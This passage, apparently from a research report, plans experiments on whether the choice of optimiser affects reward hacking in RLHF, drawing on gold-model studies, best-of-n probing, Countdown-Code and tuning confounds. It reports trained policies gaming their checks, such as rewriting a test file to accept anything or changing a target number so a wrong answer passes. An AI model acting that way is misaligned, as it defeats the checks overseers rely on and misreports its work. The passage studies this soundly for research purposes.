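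In RL, larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ and nearly the same $\alpha$. Gao and colleagues link $\alpha$ to errors that behave like random noise, and $\beta$ to errors that appear once responses stop resembling the reward model's training data. Fitting both constants for each gradient optimiser would therefore suggest which kind of error the optimiser changes. However, the formulas are convenient summaries rather than laws. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fits methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well.

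Recent studies use the same design with newer models. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70B gold model to label up to 300,000 comparisons, and trained proxies of 0.6B to 4B parameters with AdamW. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach. This peak grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, although $\log M$ fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy. A curve like this can express an optimiser's effect as an equivalent change in the amount of data. If reward models trained with Muon on 10,000 comparisons peaked as high as those trained with AdamW on 20,000, switching to Muon would help as much as doubling the data.

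Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained policies as well as reward models in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their main setting used a 1B Pythia policy that summarises Reddit posts, a 1B proxy reward model and an 8B gold reward model. Before RL, the policy's summaries scored higher than human-written ones 15.7% of the time under the gold model. With Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide advantages by their standard deviation, this win rate rose to 55.8% and then fell to 21.0% by the end of training. The decline is large enough to leave room for one optimiser to do better or worse than another.

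Optimisers may respond differently to label noise, so a result obtained with perfect labels might not carry over to human ones. Gao and colleagues always labelled the response their gold model scored higher as the preferred one, whereas InstructGPT's labellers disagreed with each other roughly a quarter of the time. Aouad and colleagues imitated human inconsistency by drawing labels from the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of them, mostly in pairs with similar scores. Reversing labels at random is simpler but corrupts obvious comparisons as often as close ones.

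### Probing a reward model with best-of-n

Best-of-$n$ can test the reward model's optimiser without training a policy, so the policy's optimiser, learning rate and RL algorithm can't affect the result. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) provide a design to copy in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They took a public set of 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, all written by a 1.4B Pythia model and scored by a gold model trained on human preferences. They trained small Pythia proxies on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 comparisons, with either no label noise or 25% of labels reversed at random. They trained each of the eight combinations with four seeds, giving 32 reward models. They then used each reward model to score the responses to 800 prompts and measured how the gold score of its chosen response changed with $n$.

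A toy model from the same paper shows what such a curve looks like. Proxy scores $x$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the gold score is

$$g(x) = \frac{x^p (1 - x)}{C}$$

where $C$ scales the best possible gold score to 1. With $p = 3$ (Khalaf and colleagues use 12), $C$ is 27/256. The gold score rises with the proxy score up to 0.75 and then falls, reaching zero for the response that the proxy likes most. The chosen response has an average proxy score of $n/(n+1)$ and an average gold score of

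$$\frac{n}{C\,(n+p)(n+p+1)}$$

The last column of the table gives the gold score if the reward model had ranked the same responses perfectly.

| n | KL | Proxy score | Gold score | Gold score with perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.98 |

Increasing the number of samples from 1 to 4 improves both scores. Increasing it to 16 raises the proxy score further but leaves the gold score lower than with no selection at all. The final column shows that 16 samples nearly always include an excellent response, but this reward model scores a worse one higher. Whether an experimenter who tests only one value of $n$ judges the reward model useful or harmful therefore depends on whether that value is 4 or 16.

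The experimenter doesn't need to draw new samples for each $n$. If a pool of $N$ responses is sorted from the lowest proxy score to the highest, the response in position $i$ is the best of a random group of $n$ with probability

$$\binom{i-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

With four responses and $n = 2$, these probabilities are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The expected gold score is the sum of each response's probability times its gold score. Reward models trained with SGD, AdamW and Muon can all rank the same pool of responses with the same gold scores, so luck in sampling the pool affects them all alike.

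The same pool can also show how the ideal KL-penalised policy would behave. Aouad and colleagues weighted each response by the exponential of its proxy score, as in the formula for the optimal policy, and averaged the gold scores with those weights. This estimates how much hacking a reward model's errors would cause without any effect from the policy optimiser.

Some curves in Khalaf and colleagues' study differed from the toy example. Hacking was more pronounced with noisy labels and with less training data. With some proxies the true reward fell as soon as $n$ rose above 1, and with a few it stayed flat or fell and then recovered at large $n$.

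Gao and colleagues provide a baseline for testing the hypothesis that an optimiser can change a reward model's errors without changing its overall accuracy. They plotted the gold score at $n = 1{,}000$ against each reward model's loss on held-out comparisons, for many combinations of model size and data size, and found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss are equally robust. All the reward models were trained with Adam, so the obvious next step is to add points for SGD and Muon and check whether they follow the same trend.

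Best-of-n, however, stays fairly close to the starting policy. Choosing the best of 12,600 responses gives a KL of only about 8.4, while Ono and colleagues' policy reached its highest gold score at a KL of about 100. An exploit that the starting policy produces once in a million responses has roughly a 1% chance of appearing in a pool of 12,600. Best-of-n is therefore a good test for padding and other common exploits, but it can miss rare ones that RL would find and reinforce.

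### An exact check: Countdown-Code

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a test bed in which no model has to judge the true reward. The task comes from a number game. The policy receives several numbers and a target, and has to write an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and equals the target. For 6, 83, 96 and 10 with a target of 57, one answer is 83 − 96 ÷ 6 − 10.

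The policy receives the problem as two Python files and returns edited versions of both. *solution.py* contains the numbers, the target and an empty space for the expression, and *test.py* contains a function that checks the expression. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward is 1 if a separate program confirms that the expression solves the original problem. The policy never trains on the true reward. A response is a hack if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0.

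Because the policy can edit both files, it can cheat in two ways. In one example, a 7B policy failed to find an answer to the problem above and rewrote the test to accept anything. In another, a 3B policy found an expression that equals 175 and changed the target to 175.

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models of 3B to 8B parameters with GRPO alone. Only two learned to hack. The other six improved at the real task, even though the loophole was available throughout training.

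Khalifa and colleagues next tested the effect of fine-tuning a policy on data that includes a few examples of cheating. They asked OpenAI's o4-mini model for 16,000 worked solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, a common way to filter training data. About 1.2% of these passed because o4-mini had cheated when it could not find an answer. After fine-tuning on this data, the models still hardly ever hacked. But RL then raised the hacking rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not hacked before, to 96.3%. When they removed the cheating examples and repeated both stages, the same model's hacking rate stayed near zero and its true reward reached about 0.78. This is good evidence that the cheating examples caused the hacking, although Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked even after training on them.

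### Matching the test bed to the optimiser

Countdown-Code has no learned reward model, so it can test only the policy's optimiser.

| Test bed | Tests the reward model's optimiser | Tests the policy's optimiser | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold model with best-of-n | Yes | No | Misses exploits that the starting policy rarely produces |
| Gold model with policy training | Yes | Yes | The gold model can be wrong |
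| Countdown-Code | No | Yes | Covers only obvious cheating within a single response |

The crossed design, which varies both optimisers, therefore needs a gold model and policy training. Best-of-n is a sensible first step for testing the reward model's optimiser. If reward models trained with different optimisers produce the same curves on a shared pool of responses, a difference could still appear only in policies that move much further from the starting model.

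Khalifa and colleagues trained all their Countdown-Code models with AdamW. They updated all the weights of the 3B and 4B models, but trained the 7B and 8B models with LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix and learns two thin matrices whose product is added to it. With LoRA, Muon would equalise the singular values of the updates to the thin matrices, not those of the change to the full matrix. A comparison of AdamW and Muon under LoRA might therefore not hold for training that updates all the weights, so the smaller models are a better choice for comparing optimisers.

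### The gap between proxy and true reward

The most direct measure of hacking is how much more the policy has gained in proxy reward than in true reward:

$$\text{gap} = \Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \Delta_{\text{true}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the change since the start of training. Gao and colleagues treat this gap as a sign of how far a policy has exploited its reward model. It requires both rewards to be on a common scale. They subtracted the starting policy's average score from each reward model's scores and gave the gold scores a variance of 1. They then stretched or shrank each proxy's scores until these best matched the gold model's confidence on held-out pairs.

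The gap between proxy and true reward can grow even while a policy's responses improve. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. On average, each point of proxy reward gained then brings half a point of true reward. A policy that gains 4 points of proxy reward gains 2 points of true reward, so its gap is 2. A policy that gains only 1 point of proxy reward has a gap of 0.5 because it has learned less. Comparing final gaps would therefore favour whichever optimiser trains more slowly, so comparing optimisers at equal proxy reward is a better main measure.

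In Countdown-Code, the proxy and true rewards are both either 0 or 1. The average proxy reward minus the average true reward therefore equals the hacking rate minus the share of responses that solve the problem but fail the test, which could happen if a policy returns a correct expression with a broken test file. This difference is close to the hacking rate only when such responses are rare.

### The hacking rate

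The hacking rate is easy to interpret when every response is clearly a hack or not, but it depends on which responses are counted. In a hypothetical example, a policy trained with optimiser A passes the test on 10 of 100 responses, all by cheating, while a policy trained with optimiser B passes on 80 of 100, including 40 by cheating. Successful hacks make up 10% of all responses for A and 40% for B, but 100% of passing responses for A and 50% for B.

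| | Hacks among all responses | Hacks among responses that pass | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser A | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| Optimiser B | 40% | 50% | 40% |

Which optimiser looks safer can depend on whether the hacking rate is calculated over all responses or only those that pass the visible tests. Khalifa and colleagues counted only passing solutions when they tested their trained models on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. They argue that a policy that fails every test would otherwise have a low hacking rate only because it is incapable. But the rate over all responses shows how much hacked output a user would receive. An experiment should report both rates, together with the true reward.

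Sampling settings also affect the measured rate. The policy that hacked 96.3% of the time when it always chose the most likely next token hacked 85.0% of the time with ordinary random sampling. An optimiser that makes a policy more certain of its choices could change the rate in only one of these settings, so a comparison should use the same setting for all policies and preferably test both.

Countdown-Code's definition also leaves out responses that solve the problem correctly and rewrite the test. Such a response earns true reward, but it may show that the policy has learned to tamper with tests. Recording every change to *test.py* would reveal these cases.

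Tasks without an exact check require a judgement about what counts as a hack, because a solution that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones may just contain a mistake. On HumanEval, Khalifa and colleagues used a small GPT-5 model as a judge to separate deliberate shortcuts, such as returning the expected outputs directly, from ordinary errors. By this measure, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's hacking rate rose from 4% before fine-tuning to 41% after RL on Countdown-Code. The judge's agreement with human labels ranged from moderate to substantial across HumanEval and a harder set of problems. This agreement is enough to detect a change that large, but perhaps not a difference of a few percentage points between optimisers.

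### Accuracy on the policy's own outputs

A reward model can remain accurate on its original test set while becoming unreliable on the responses the policy now writes. Every 50 steps, Ono and colleagues took pairs of the policy's latest responses and checked whether the proxy and gold models preferred the same one. Under ordinary training, agreement fell towards 50%, the rate expected from guessing, as the policy moved away from its starting model.

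This measure helps explain why hacking happens, but it is a poor substitute for true reward. Ono and colleagues' training method gives less weight to responses whose advantage could easily change sign if the reward model's output head were slightly different. On a Qwen2.5-1.5B policy, making the method more cautious raised the proxy's average accuracy from 67.1% to 71.7%, but lowered the policy's final win rate from 66.0% to 53.6%. The more cautious policy stayed where the reward model was reliable and improved less. An optimiser that barely changed the policy would score well on this measure for the same reason.

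The proxy's accuracy can also fall without hacking. If a policy's responses to a prompt become nearly identical, every comparison between them is close, and the proxy will get more of them wrong even if all the responses are good. Comparing the latest responses with a fixed set from the starting policy would help distinguish this from a real loss of accuracy.

### Length and other specific cues

Measuring a particular cue, such as length, flattery or edits to a test file, shows what a policy has learned to do. It can also link a reward model's biases to the behaviour of the policy trained on its scores. But a policy may exploit something that nobody thought to measure. Ono and colleagues limited their Pythia summaries to 53 tokens, which left little room for padding. Their policy still hacked the reward, and in one example it wrote disconnected phrases separated by slashes, which a measure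 of length would have missed.

The exploit can also vary between models and training procedures. In Countdown-Code, the 7B policy that had seen cheating examples almost always rewrote the test, while a 3B policy trained with RL alone always changed the target. Counting only rewritten tests would give the 3B policy a hacking rate of zero, when it was about 60%. Different optimisers might also lead policies to different exploits, so a lower rate of one exploit is reassuring only if the total hacking rate has fallen too.

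### Floors and ceilings

Countdown-Code can easily produce ties between optimisers. The six models that did not hack it without contaminated data would probably have hacking rates near 0% with any reasonable optimiser. A policy that hacks 96.3% of the time under AdamW leaves almost no room for another optimiser to increase that rate.

Khalifa and colleagues' experiments suggest two ways to stay between these extremes. One is to use Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which reached a hacking rate of about 60% without contaminated data when all its weights were updated. The other is to adjust how many of the fine-tuning examples are hacks. When 5% of 2,000 examples were hacks, the hacking rate levelled off at about 19% for Qwen2.5-3B and 40% for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. With 10% or 20% hacks, both reached roughly 45% to 52%. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% in every case, and the share of hacks affected only how quickly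 it got there. Where final rates are all high, an experimenter can instead compare when hacking begins, though this may vary a lot between runs.

These two options test different things, because a policy that has never seen the exploit has to discover it, while one that has seen examples only has to repeat it more often. The hypothesis that amplified noise helps a policy find rare tricks is mainly about discovery, so a test with contaminated data could miss the effect. If the experimenter does use contaminated data, every RL run should start from the same fine-tuned model. Otherwise the optimisers might also differ in how well they learned the cheating examples, and the result would mix that difference with their effect during RL.

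Gold-model setups have similar limits. Gao and colleagues' reward models were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and no optimiser could perform well with so little data. A reward model can also be too good for studying hacking. When Ono and colleagues used five times as many preference pairs, up from about 116,000, their Pythia policy's final win rate under ordinary training rose from 21.0% to 63.3%, so there was much less hacking to study. A short pilot with AdamW can find an amount of data that produces a clear but incomplete decline in true reward.

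### When the gold model is wrong too

A gold model is also a learned reward model and has its own errors. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, the question was what is full of holes but still holds water. The gold model scored "A sponge" at 0.48, lower than the 0.55 it gave an answer that described a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in.

Such errors matter most when the proxy shares them, because the gold score can then miss a hack, as the uncorrected Arena-Hard-Auto scores did with padded answers. Shared errors are more likely in a gold-model setup, because the proxy learns its preferences from the gold model's labels. They could even reverse a comparison between optimisers. Suppose the gold model prefers longer answers, and a reward model trained with AdamW learns this preference more faithfully than one trained with SGD. The policy trained against the AdamW reward model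 would write longer answers and receive a higher gold score, so AdamW would seem to have reduced hacking.

Ono and colleagues checked for this kind of problem by judging the same finished policies with other models. One of these, Gemma-3-27B, is from a different family than the policies, the proxies and the gold models.

| Judge | Ordinary training (Dr.GRPO) | Ono and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
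| Gold model used in training | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 28.6% | 78.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13.3% | 43.7% |

The ranking stayed the same, but the difference between the two methods ranged from about 30 to 50 percentage points. A second judge can therefore support a conclusion about which optimiser hacks less, but the size of the effect remains uncertain. It would also not reveal a bias that most judges share, which is probably the case for a preference for length.

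An experimenter could avoid relying on a gold model by combining the two kinds of test bed. A program would label pairs of answers to mathematics problems by whether they are correct, and a reward model trained on those labels would score new answers without access to the program's checks. A policy would train against these scores while the program measured the policy's true accuracy. This design could test both optimisers because the true reward would be exact, while the proxy would still be a learned model with exploitable errors. It would cover only tasks with checkable answers, so studying hacking in open-ended writing would still require a gold model.

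## Learning rates, step sizes and other tuning confounds

On any of these test beds, the experimenter has to choose a learning rate for each optimiser, and a poor choice can create a difference in reward hacking or hide one. Giving every optimiser the same rate doesn't help, because the rate multiplies a different quantity in each update rule.

### What one learning rate means to three optimisers

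SGD multiplies the learning rate by the gradient, which can be tiny in RL. Measurements by Mukherjee and colleagues imply that the typical gradient for most weights was between about $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$. With a gradient of $3 \times 10^{-7}$ and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, SGD moves a weight by only $3 \times 10^{-13}$.

AdamW divides by the size of the gradient, so a weight can move by about as much as the learning rate. It usually moves less, because AdamW averages gradients that partly cancel. If successive gradients were unrelated, averaging with the usual $\beta_1 = 0.9$ would leave this fraction of their typical size:

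$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1}{1.9}} \approx 0.23$$

At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, that predicts an update RMS of $2.3 \times 10^{-7}$. Ruan and colleagues measured an average of $2.0 \times 10^{-7}$ over a full run.

The size of Muon's updates depends on the shape of the matrix. Every singular value of $UV^\top$ is 1, so its entries are generally smaller in larger matrices. In the version Ruan and colleagues used, the update RMS is $\eta/\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{in}}}$, where $d_{\mathrm{in}}$ is the number of inputs to the layer. The table uses $d_{\mathrm{in}} = 896$, the value for most matrices in their smallest model.

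| Optimiser | Update RMS at a rate of $10^{-6}$ | Rate needed for an update RMS of $2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | $3 \times 10^{-13}$ | 0.7 |
| AdamW | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
| Muon | $3 \times 10^{-8}$ | $6 \times 10^{-6}$ |

The SGD row fits the results of Mukherjee and colleagues, who tried five learning rates from 0.001 to 10. Final reward was similar at 0.1 and 1 but lower at 0.01, and training crashed at 10.

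### Why an undertuned policy can look safe

A policy that has barely changed in training has had little chance to find an exploit. Ruan and colleagues trained a 0.5B model on WebShop, a simulated online shop, using AdamW at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and Muon at two learning rates. Late in training, the AdamW policy completed 0.8% of its tasks, while the Muon policies completed 16.8% at the lower rate and 68.9% at the higher one. If the shop had contained a loophole that took some skill to reach, AdamW would probably have had the lowest hacking rate, but this would have been little evidence of how AdamW behaves at other learning rates.

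Too high a learning rate can have the same effect, because a broken policy does not hack either. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, AdamW's success rate fell to zero at learning rates of $10^{-5}$ and above, and at $3 \times 10^{-5}$ the policy stopped producing valid actions. Comparing policies at equal proxy reward guards against both problems.

Conversely, an optimiser with too high a learning rate could look more prone to hacking at a fixed training step even if the update rule made no difference, because the learning rate affects when hacking starts.

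### Muon and AdamW on household tasks

Ruan and colleagues' main experiment shows how much a comparison can depend on learning rates, although it measured task success rather than reward hacking. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on ALFWorld for 200 updates and averaged its success over the last 25. The three RL algorithms they used were GRPO, which gives every action in an attempt the same credit; GiGPO, which also compares actions taken from the same situation; and GraphGPO, which credits actions that bring the agent closer to its goal.

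The AdamW runs used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. The Muon runs used $10^{-5}$ or $3 \times 10^{-5}$ for the hidden matrices and trained the remaining weights with AdamW at $10^{-6}$. Every combination had five seeds, and each Muon run had a matching AdamW run with the same model, tasks and other settings. The table gives Muon's average lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| RL algorithm | Muon at $10^{-5}$ | Muon at $3 \times 10^{-5}$ |
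|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 9.5 (0.9 to 18.2) | 11.0 (−3.4 to 25.4) |
| GiGPO | 2.7 (−18.6 to 23.9) | 23.7 (3.5 to 43.9) |
| GraphGPO | 12.3 (7.5 to 17.0) | 11.0 (3.4 to 18.7) |

At the higher rate, Muon won 14 of the 15 pairs. In a separate comparison across model sizes, also with GiGPO, Muon raised the 0.5B model's late success from 29.0% to 54.6%. The 1.5B model had little room to improve, and AdamW finished slightly ahead on it, with 92.6% to Muon's 91.0%.

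A sweep of AdamW's learning rate on the 0.5B model checked whether the baseline was too weak. The figures are average late success.

| AdamW learning rate | GiGPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 34.5% | 10.5% |
| $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 28.2% | 8.7% |
| $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0% | 0% |
| $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0% | Not tested |

The sweep makes it unlikely that Muon did better only because AdamW's learning rate was too low. But AdamW's best average came at the lowest rate in the sweep, so a lower one might have done better. Under GiGPO, Muon's best result came at the higher of only two rates, so its best rate is also unknown. Results also varied widely by seed. GiGPO runs with AdamW at $3 \times 10^{-6}$ ranged from 2.6% to 62.8%, so experiments with a single seed could have led to very different conclusions.

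### Matching the size of the updates

To find the AdamW rate that gives the same update RMS as a Muon rate, Ruan and colleagues use

$$\eta_{\mathrm{matched}} \approx \frac{\eta_{\mathrm{Muon}}}{c\,\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{in}}}}, \qquad c \approx 0.2$$

where $c$ is AdamW's update RMS divided by its learning rate. For a matrix with 896 inputs, $\sqrt{896}$ is 29.9, so a Muon rate of $10^{-5}$ corresponds to

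$$\frac{10^{-5}}{0.2 \times 29.9} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{-6}$$

and $3 \times 10^{-5}$ corresponds to $5 \times 10^{-6}$. The same model also has matrices with 4,864 inputs, for which a Muon rate of $10^{-5}$ corresponds to only $0.7 \times 10^{-6}$. No single AdamW rate matches Muon in every layer.

High-rate Muon's update RMS in the hidden matrices was 3.53 times AdamW's in a five-step test and about 4 times AdamW's over a full run. Ruan and colleagues then trained with a version of Muon that gives every matrix an update RMS of about 0.2 times the learning rate. This version's updates were 0.80 times the size of AdamW's, and its success fell to 25.5%, below AdamW's 38.4%.

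The matched version of Muon changed the balance between layers as well as the step size, so the comparison doesn't establish that Muon's advantage came from its larger steps, though that is the obvious explanation. Standard Muon moves the weights of the smaller-input matrices 2.3 times as far as those of the larger-input ones, while the matched version moves them all equally. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents them from isolating the effect of the update's direction. The control is also only one matched comparison under GiGPO, where results vary widely between seeds.

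Their own lower-rate runs provide another check. Muon's step size is proportional to its learning rate, so at $10^{-5}$ its updates should have been about 1.2 to 1.35 times the size of AdamW's, with the usual balance between layers. At that rate Muon still led by 9.5 points under GRPO and 12.3 under GraphGPO, but by only 2.7 under GiGPO. Larger steps may explain much of the gain under GiGPO and less under the other two algorithms.

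The experimenter can instead match step sizes by enlarging AdamW's steps. Tripling AdamW's learning rate to $3 \times 10^{-6}$ brings its update RMS close to that of high-rate Muon, but under GiGPO this made AdamW erratic and slightly worse on average. AdamW did better with small steps and Muon with large ones, so a hacking experiment should match the optimisers at two or more step sizes, including one that suits AdamW and one that suits Muon.

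Update RMS is also only one measure of step size. In a 1.5B model, Ruan and colleagues measured how evenly each update spread over the available directions, on a scale from near 0 to 1. AdamW's updates scored 0.015 and Muon's about 0.6. At equal RMS, the strongest direction in AdamW's update is therefore about $\sqrt{0.6/0.015} \approx 6$ times as strong as Muon's. If the 0.5B model behaved similarly, high-rate Muon took larger steps than AdamW by RMS but smaller ones in the strongest direction, which might help explain why it stayed stable. An experimenter who matches RMS should also report the strength of the strongest direction.

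The conversion factor $c$ may not carry over to reward models. Mukherjee and colleagues measured nearly unrelated gradients in RL, which suit a value of 0.2, but closely aligned gradients in imitation training, which would make $c$ close to 1. It is safer to run a few updates with each optimiser from the same checkpoint, measure the change in each matrix and adjust the learning rates until the changes match. Repeating the measurement later in training would show whether they still match.

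### How tuning has changed optimiser rankings

Researchers who compare optimisers on ordinary performance have made these mistakes. Wilson and colleagues reported in 2017 that Adam generalised worse than SGD on every task they tried, but they tuned only the learning rate and its decay. In *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2019), Choi, Shallue and colleagues tuned all the settings of each optimiser and found that Adam never did worse than SGD, with or without momentum. They concluded that the range of settings searched may be the most important factor in published rankings.

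There is also a theoretical reason to expect Adam to do at least as well as SGD with momentum when the tuning search is thorough enough and includes $\epsilon$. Adam divides each weight's update by $\sqrt{V} + \epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is much larger than $\sqrt{V}$, every weight has almost the same divisor, and Adam behaves like SGD with momentum. Most experimenters leave $\epsilon$ at its tiny default value, which rules out those settings.

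The same problem affects comparisons of newer optimisers. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that changing only AdamW's learning rate in a widely used recipe could nearly double its training speed on a small model, a gain similar to those claimed for several new optimisers. When they tuned every optimiser carefully, the largest speed-up over AdamW was 1.4 times, and at 1.2 billion parameters it was about 1.1 times. Small errors in one setting could reverse the optimisers' ranking.

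Studies that tune optimisers carefully still disagree on some rankings. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained 2,900 models using about 30,000 GPU-hours and ranked MARS, a variant of AdamW, above Muon. Wen and colleagues ranked them the other way round, and attribute the difference mainly to batch size and partly to tuning. Both groups measured how well models predict text, so we can't tell from either ranking which optimiser leads to less reward hacking.

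### A tuning protocol

These comparisons suggest the following procedure for a hacking experiment.

1. List the settings that each optimiser may change. Choi and colleagues count AdamW with a fixed $\epsilon$ and AdamW with a tuned $\epsilon$ as different optimisers, because they search different sets of update rules.
2. Sweep each optimiser's learning rate in coarse steps, such as factors of three. If the best value lies at the edge of the range, extend the range and give the other optimisers the same number of extra runs.
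3. Search more finely around the best value. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) describes GRPO sweeps in factors of 2 or $\sqrt{2}$, with a separate sweep for each combination of starting model and optimiser.
4. Tune the other important settings one at a time. Wen and colleagues kept a change only if it improved the loss by more than a fixed threshold, and repeated the search until nothing helped.
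5. Train new seeds at the chosen settings, so that a lucky run during the search cannot decide the result.
6. Publish the proxy reward, true reward, KL divergence and hacking rate for every learning rate, including the runs that failed.

An equal search budget means giving each optimiser the same number of full training runs, but even that is not perfectly fair. A Muon recipe has two learning rates, one for the hidden matrices and one for the weights that AdamW trains. Ruan and colleagues fixed the second rate at $10^{-6}$, while the GRPO runs in *The Ephemeral Cost* used one rate for both groups of weights. AdamW also benefits from years of experience with its default settings. Mukherjee and colleagues gave SGD the tuning advantage in their comparison, trying five learning rates for SGD and only one for AdamW.

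Wen and colleagues recommend comparing optimisers only at their final checkpoints, because the ranking can change as the learning rate decays. A reward hacking experiment can't fully follow this advice, because it needs earlier checkpoints to compare policies at equal KL or equal proxy reward. Those checkpoints are easier to compare when the learning rate is constant, as it was for the runs in *The Ephemeral Cost*.

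### What to tune for

The metric used to choose the learning rate can determine the result of a reward hacking experiment. In a hypothetical task, the proxy reward is the share of responses that pass a visible test, and the true reward is the share that are correct. Every correct response passes, so the hacking rate is the proxy reward minus the true reward.

| Optimiser and rate | Proxy reward | True reward | Hacking rate |
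|---|---|---|---|
| A, low | 50% | 48% | 2% |
| A, medium | 70% | 60% | 10% |
| A, high | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| B, low | 45% | 44% | 1% |
| B, medium | 75% | 62% | 13% |
| B, high | 80% | 55% | 25% |

Tuning on proxy reward selects the high learning rate for both optimisers, and the hacking rate is then higher with A than with B (60% versus 25%). If both are tuned on true reward instead, the medium learning rate is selected, and the hacking rate is slightly higher with B (13% versus 10%). Tuning on proxy reward can select for hacking because hacking is one way to increase proxy reward.

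Proxy reward is still the better tuning target for measuring the total effect of switching optimisers. But many developers would reject a policy that had moved too far from its starting model, so an experimenter could choose the learning rate that gives the highest proxy reward while keeping KL divergence from that model within a fixed limit.

A useful second analysis would tune the optimisers on a version of the task without the loophole. In Countdown-Code, for example, the experimenter could block the policy from editing the test file, choose each optimiser's best learning rate, and then train at those rates with editing allowed. This would give each optimiser a rate suited to the task without selecting for or against hacking. The best rate might change with the loophole present, which is another reason to publish the whole sweep.

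Adam can imitate SGD with momentum if $\epsilon$ is tuned too, so with enough tuning on true reward, AdamW should not end up with less true reward than SGD with momentum. If AdamW hacks more in practice, that result reflects the settings people choose for it and does not show that AdamW must hack more.

### Settings that interact with the optimiser

*ODIN* (2024), an early example of tuning RL settings with reward hacking in mind, varied the learning rate, KL weight, PPO clipping, reward clipping and the number of responses collected before each round of updates. It used response length as a sign of hacking, plotted a language model's ratings of the responses against their length, and compared settings by the best rating achieved at each length. Tuning helped, but no simple rule emerged. A reward model with a separate output for length, which was discarded before RL, did better than the ordinary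 reward model, even when the ordinary model was tuned more. The same kind of plot would suit a comparison of optimisers because it uses every run and does not depend on one choice of learning rate.

The KL weight can change which learning rates are usable. In the *ODIN* sweeps, a larger KL weight limited growth in response length but also lowered the ratings, because the policy stayed closer to its starting point. Ruan and colleagues kept the KL weight fixed and note that tuning it with the learning rate might change which rates are stable. AdamW might therefore tolerate larger steps with a larger KL weight. The main comparison should use one KL weight for all optimisers, with a second weight as a check.

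PPO clipping can restrain one optimiser more than another. When the policy is updated only once on each batch of responses, every probability ratio is 1 and clipping does nothing. With several updates, an optimiser that takes larger steps reaches the clipping limit sooner. In the *ODIN* sweeps, tighter PPO clipping improved ratings at a given length by about 2.5 points when reward clipping was off. Gradient-norm clipping instead shrinks unusually large gradients. It caps SGD's step directly, while AdamW and Muon would cancel out shrinkage by the same factor at every step.

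*Batch size* may determine which optimiser performs best, so a result from one batch size may not hold at another. Semenov and colleagues found that optimisers based on the sign of the gradient benefited greatly from larger batches, since noise can easily flip the sign of a small gradient. RL gradients are noisy, and Fan and colleagues attribute Muon's collapse under GRPO to noise.

*Weight decay* matters a great deal in pretraining. Wen and colleagues found that the best value was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion, an optimiser with a similar update rule. It probably matters much less in short RL runs. A decay of 0.01 with a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$ shrinks each weight by only 0.006% over 200 steps. Weight decay could matter more when training a reward model at a higher learning rate or for more steps.

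*Numerical precision* matters because bf16 rounding can erase small updates. An optimiser with smaller steps could then look safe because much of its training was erased. Keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights lets small updates add up until they change the rounded weights. All runs should use the same number formats, and the experimenter should check how many weights changed.

### The optimiser used in pretraining

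Fine-tuning may work better with the optimiser used in pretraining, so a policy's starting model can bias the comparison towards one optimiser. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) pretrained two 561-million-parameter models, one with Muon and one with Adam, and fine-tuned each model with each optimiser. The table shows perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, as a fraction of its value before fine-tuning.

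| Pretraining optimiser | Fine-tuned with Muon | Fine-tuned with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 0.716 | 0.739 |
| Adam | 0.719 | 0.710 |

Each model did best when fine-tuned with the optimiser used to pretrain it. Switching optimisers also lowered the best learning rate, which suggests that large steps with the other optimiser disrupt what the model learned in pretraining. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-7B, which was pretrained with Adam, and it reached 61.7% on GSM8K with Adam and 57.4% with Muon. With LoRA, the two optimisers gave almost the same result.

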